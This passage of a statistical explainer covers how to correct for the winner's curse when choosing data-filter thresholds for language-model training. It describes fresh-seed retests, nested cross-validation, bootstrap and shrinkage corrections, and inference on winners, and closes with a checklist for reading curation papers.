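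Training five random subsets nearly doubles the compute needed for the sweep. Calculating their expected maximum score instead takes less. If random subsets average 40.5 with noise of 0.6, the best of five should score about 41.2. The winning threshold scored 42.3, which is 1.1 higher, so it is worth retesting. This comparison understates a filter's gain when its thresholds differ widely in quality, because less of the winning score is due to luck.

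Publishing the whole sweep takes almost no extra work and lets readers check all this. Otherwise they face what *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) calls the file-drawer problem, in which researchers report only the results that exceed some critical value. The record should include abandoned thresholds, every seed, and each model's answer to each question, so that others can calculate paired errors. If the fresh runs in the example do show a gain of 1.1, the curator might report: "Threshold 3 did best in a sweep of five. Four fresh runs each of this threshold and the baseline showed a gain of 1.1 points on held-out questions, with a standard error of 0.42. The gain estimated from the sweep was 1.8 points."

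### When no held-out data remain

Sometimes the sweep has already used every question, or there is no compute for fresh runs. Four kinds of correction are then available:

| Correction | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nested cross-validation | Independent examples; the tuning rule can run again inside every split | Many more training runs, if the examples are also training data |
| Bootstrap of the selection step | Independent questions; each trained model stands for its setting | No training |
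| Shrinkage towards the sweep average | True scores scatter around one average; known noise | No training beyond estimating *s* |
| Inference on winners | Roughly normal noise with known or estimable covariance; a fixed selection rule | No training, but long intervals |

*Nested cross-validation* repeats the tuning inside each split of the data. The researcher divides the examples into K parts and sets one aside. They use an inner round of cross-validation on the rest to pick the best setting, then measure the resulting model on the part set aside. They repeat this for each part and average the results to estimate the performance of the whole procedure, including tuning. Tsamardinos and colleagues count K²C + K + 1 trained models for C settings. With five parts and five settings, that is 131 models, compared with 26 for ordinary cross-validation.

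That count applies to data pruning, where the same labeled images are used for both training and testing. A language model is not trained on the benchmark questions, so a curator can choose the threshold on four-fifths of them, score it on the remaining fifth, and repeat this for each fifth without training any new models. This removes the effect of luck in the questions but not in the training runs. If every threshold has been run with two seeds, the curator can remove that too by choosing the threshold on the first set of runs and scoring it on the second, then swapping the sets and averaging the results. The estimate may be slightly low because each choice uses only part of the evidence.

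Tsamardinos and colleagues' *bootstrap correction* needs a table with one row per question and one column per threshold, recording each right and wrong answer. It then works as follows:

1. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original table.
2. Find the threshold that scores best on the drawn rows.
3. Score that threshold on the rows that the draw missed, about 37% of the total.
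4. Repeat a few hundred times and average the results.

The method works with either a single set of questions or cross-validation. In experiments, its remaining bias was similar to that of nested cross-validation. Like rotating the questions, it can't detect a lucky training run, because the same model produced every answer in a column. If several questions share a passage, the curator should draw them together. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a faster variant that draws whole folds of the data, but this can leave as few as ten folds to draw from.

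An earlier shortcut, by Tibshirani and Tibshirani, finds the difference in each fold between the chosen setting's error and the lowest error of any setting, then adds the average difference to the reported error. When folds are very small, at least one setting nearly always makes no errors in a given fold, so the method can double the reported error. Tsamardinos and colleagues give the example of a 70% error that becomes 140%.

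Other bootstrap methods estimate the bias directly, by comparing the winner's score in each resample with the same setting's score on all the questions. These methods underestimate the bias when settings are nearly tied, because a setting that leads by chance on the full set also wins too many of the resamples. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, avoid this by drawing fewer questions each time, for example 268 out of 500. This adds enough noise to outweigh the chance gaps. They then scale the estimated bias down to match the full number of questions.

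Xu and colleagues checked the correction on 14 leaderboards by picking the winner on half the tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It lowered the top score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record during 2025 were smaller than this correction. They also derive that halving the inflation takes four times as many questions. Choosing among five equally good filters on 1,000 questions inflates the winner's score by 1.3 points, and reducing that to 0.3 would take about 19,000 questions.

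A curator who has a separate pool of questions but hasn't settled on one threshold can use SIREN, a method from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). SIREN freezes a shortlist of thresholds, then splits the pool many times. It uses one part of each split to weight the candidates and the other to measure their weighted average score. Its guarantee requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, so the winner can't get all the weight. In the main experiments, the weights were so even that two candidates with accuracies of 60% and 50% would get about 52% and 48%. The result is then close to the shortlist's average score, so a curator who will deploy only the top threshold would need weights that favor high scorers more strongly.

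*Shrinkage* pulls every score towards the average of the sweep. If V is the variance of the scores across thresholds, the corrected score is

average + (1 − s²/V) × (score − average)

with the first bracket set to zero if it is negative. In the invented sweep, s² exceeds V, so every threshold shrinks all the way to the average, which gives the same gain of 1.1 as before. If V were twice s², the winner would keep half its lead over the average. The baseline stays out of the calculation, since it isn't one of the competing thresholds.

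The result is only as accurate as the assumptions about the true scores. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), an Amazon paper on product tests, reports that a Bayesian estimate of this kind removes the overstatement if the prior for the true effects is right. Because thresholds have a natural order, a curator might reasonably expect the true scores to rise and then fall smoothly instead of scattering randomly. Fitting a parabola to the five scores puts threshold 3 at 42.1 and the gain at 1.6. Five runs are too few to show which assumption is right.

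*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) examines how to interpret a high score once we know that it won. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that the usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, no longer covers the true value 95% of the time once the data have picked the winner. If the noise is independent and all the settings are equally good, coverage falls to 88% with five settings and 28% with 50.

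The conditional method finds the true scores that would make the winner's observed score unsurprising, given that it had to beat the runner-up. In the invented sweep, threshold 3 scored 42.3 and the runner-up 41.9. The estimate is the true score at which half of all results above 41.9 would fall below 42.3. That score is also 41.9, which implies a gain of 1.4 over the baseline. The 95% interval for threshold 3's true score runs from 38.9 to 43.4, so the sweep alone cannot rule out that threshold 3 is worse than the baseline. The interval extends this low because a win of only 0.4 is weak evidence of a high true score.

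Andrews and colleagues also offer a *hybrid* method that combines the conditional approach with intervals wide enough to cover all the candidates at once. For five independent scores, those wide intervals extend 1.54 points either side, here from 40.8 to 43.8. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), the hybrid method still relies on normal noise, and its interval never quite matches the ordinary one, even when the winner is far ahead. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gets shorter intervals by adding some randomness to the selection.

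None of the corrections is best in every case. Berman and colleagues found that choosing an option on one part of the data and scoring it on another worked best when the options were similar, as neighbouring thresholds usually are, and that the uncorrected score worked best when they differed widely. They also warn that removing bias adds variance, sometimes so much that it becomes hard to tell whether the winner beats the existing option. Eight fresh training runs avoid most of these difficulties, so they are preferable to a correction when the curator can do them.

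### Is this much care excessive?

In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) argue that nested cross-validation is often excessive for people who only need a good model. Their objection deserves attention partly because Cawley also co-wrote the classic warning about selection bias. On 115 data sets, they compared nested cross-validation with ordinary cross-validation, which uses the same set of scores to tune the settings and pick the algorithm. Among 12 algorithms, the two procedures picked the same one 62% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Among the three strongest, they agreed 71% of the time.

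When the choices differed, it hardly mattered, because their accuracy on new data typically differed by less than the error in estimating it. Comparing algorithms was still worthwhile, since always using the one that was strongest on average lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

A single filter threshold fits their conditions well, because the algorithms they tested had at most three settings to tune. Someone who needs a reasonable threshold for a private project, and will never report the gain, can stop after running the sweep and picking the best-scoring threshold, or the loosest one if several tie.

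Wainer and Cawley say that their results do not apply to a scientist who wants to show that one algorithm is better than another. Ordinary cross-validation ranked gradient boosting first on average, while nested cross-validation ranked it third. They suggest that gradient boosting's one extra setting gave it more room to fit chance patterns. A tuned filter has the same advantage over an untuned baseline. They are also less confident about methods with very different numbers of settings, as when an AI agent rewrites a whole filter. The size of the gain also matters to private users if they use it to decide whether to pay for a classifier or discard nine-tenths of the text.

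### Do held-out tasks stay held out?

When teams build on the filters with the best published held-out scores, they introduce the same kind of selection bias as choosing the best threshold in a sweep. Suppose ten teams each test one filter with the retest above, all ten filters are equally good, and everyone adopts the one with the largest reported gain. With independent errors of 0.42 points, that gain will be about 0.65 points too high on average, even if every team followed the protocol perfectly.

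This is a good reason to renew held-out sets rather than do without them. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 each had four held-out benchmarks, with only MMLU-Pro in common. Another option is to use new material. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* drew its evaluation examples only from sources dated January to mid-July 2026. A team that has to reuse an old test can count the earlier uses and compare its result with the best of that many random tries.

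Fresh seeds remain useful whatever happens to the questions, because nobody can tell from an earlier paper which future training run will score well by chance. A team that adopts a published filter should therefore retrain the filter and the baseline with fresh seeds before relying on the gain.

### A checklist for reading a curation paper

- **Count the tries.** Include thresholds, metrics, checkpoints and filters that the researchers abandoned. If the paper gives no count, the winner's luck could be large.
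- **Find the score that picked the threshold.** If it also supplies the headline gain, expect inflation of about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise with five nearly tied settings and 1.5 with ten.
- **Check what the error bars repeat.** Scoring one trained model three times says nothing about variation between training runs.
- **Compare the lead with its standard error.** A lead of less than two standard errors is weak evidence even without selection.
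- **Look at the baseline.** It should come from the same pool and have the same training budget, tuning and number of seeds.
- **Follow one setting through all the results.** A paper that switches to the best version in each row is reporting a recipe that nobody could have chosen in advance.
- **See whether the winner lies at the edge of the range.** If so, the best threshold may be one that nobody tested.
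- **Look for different tasks and larger models.** Without them, the gain may apply only to the benchmark and model size in the sweep.
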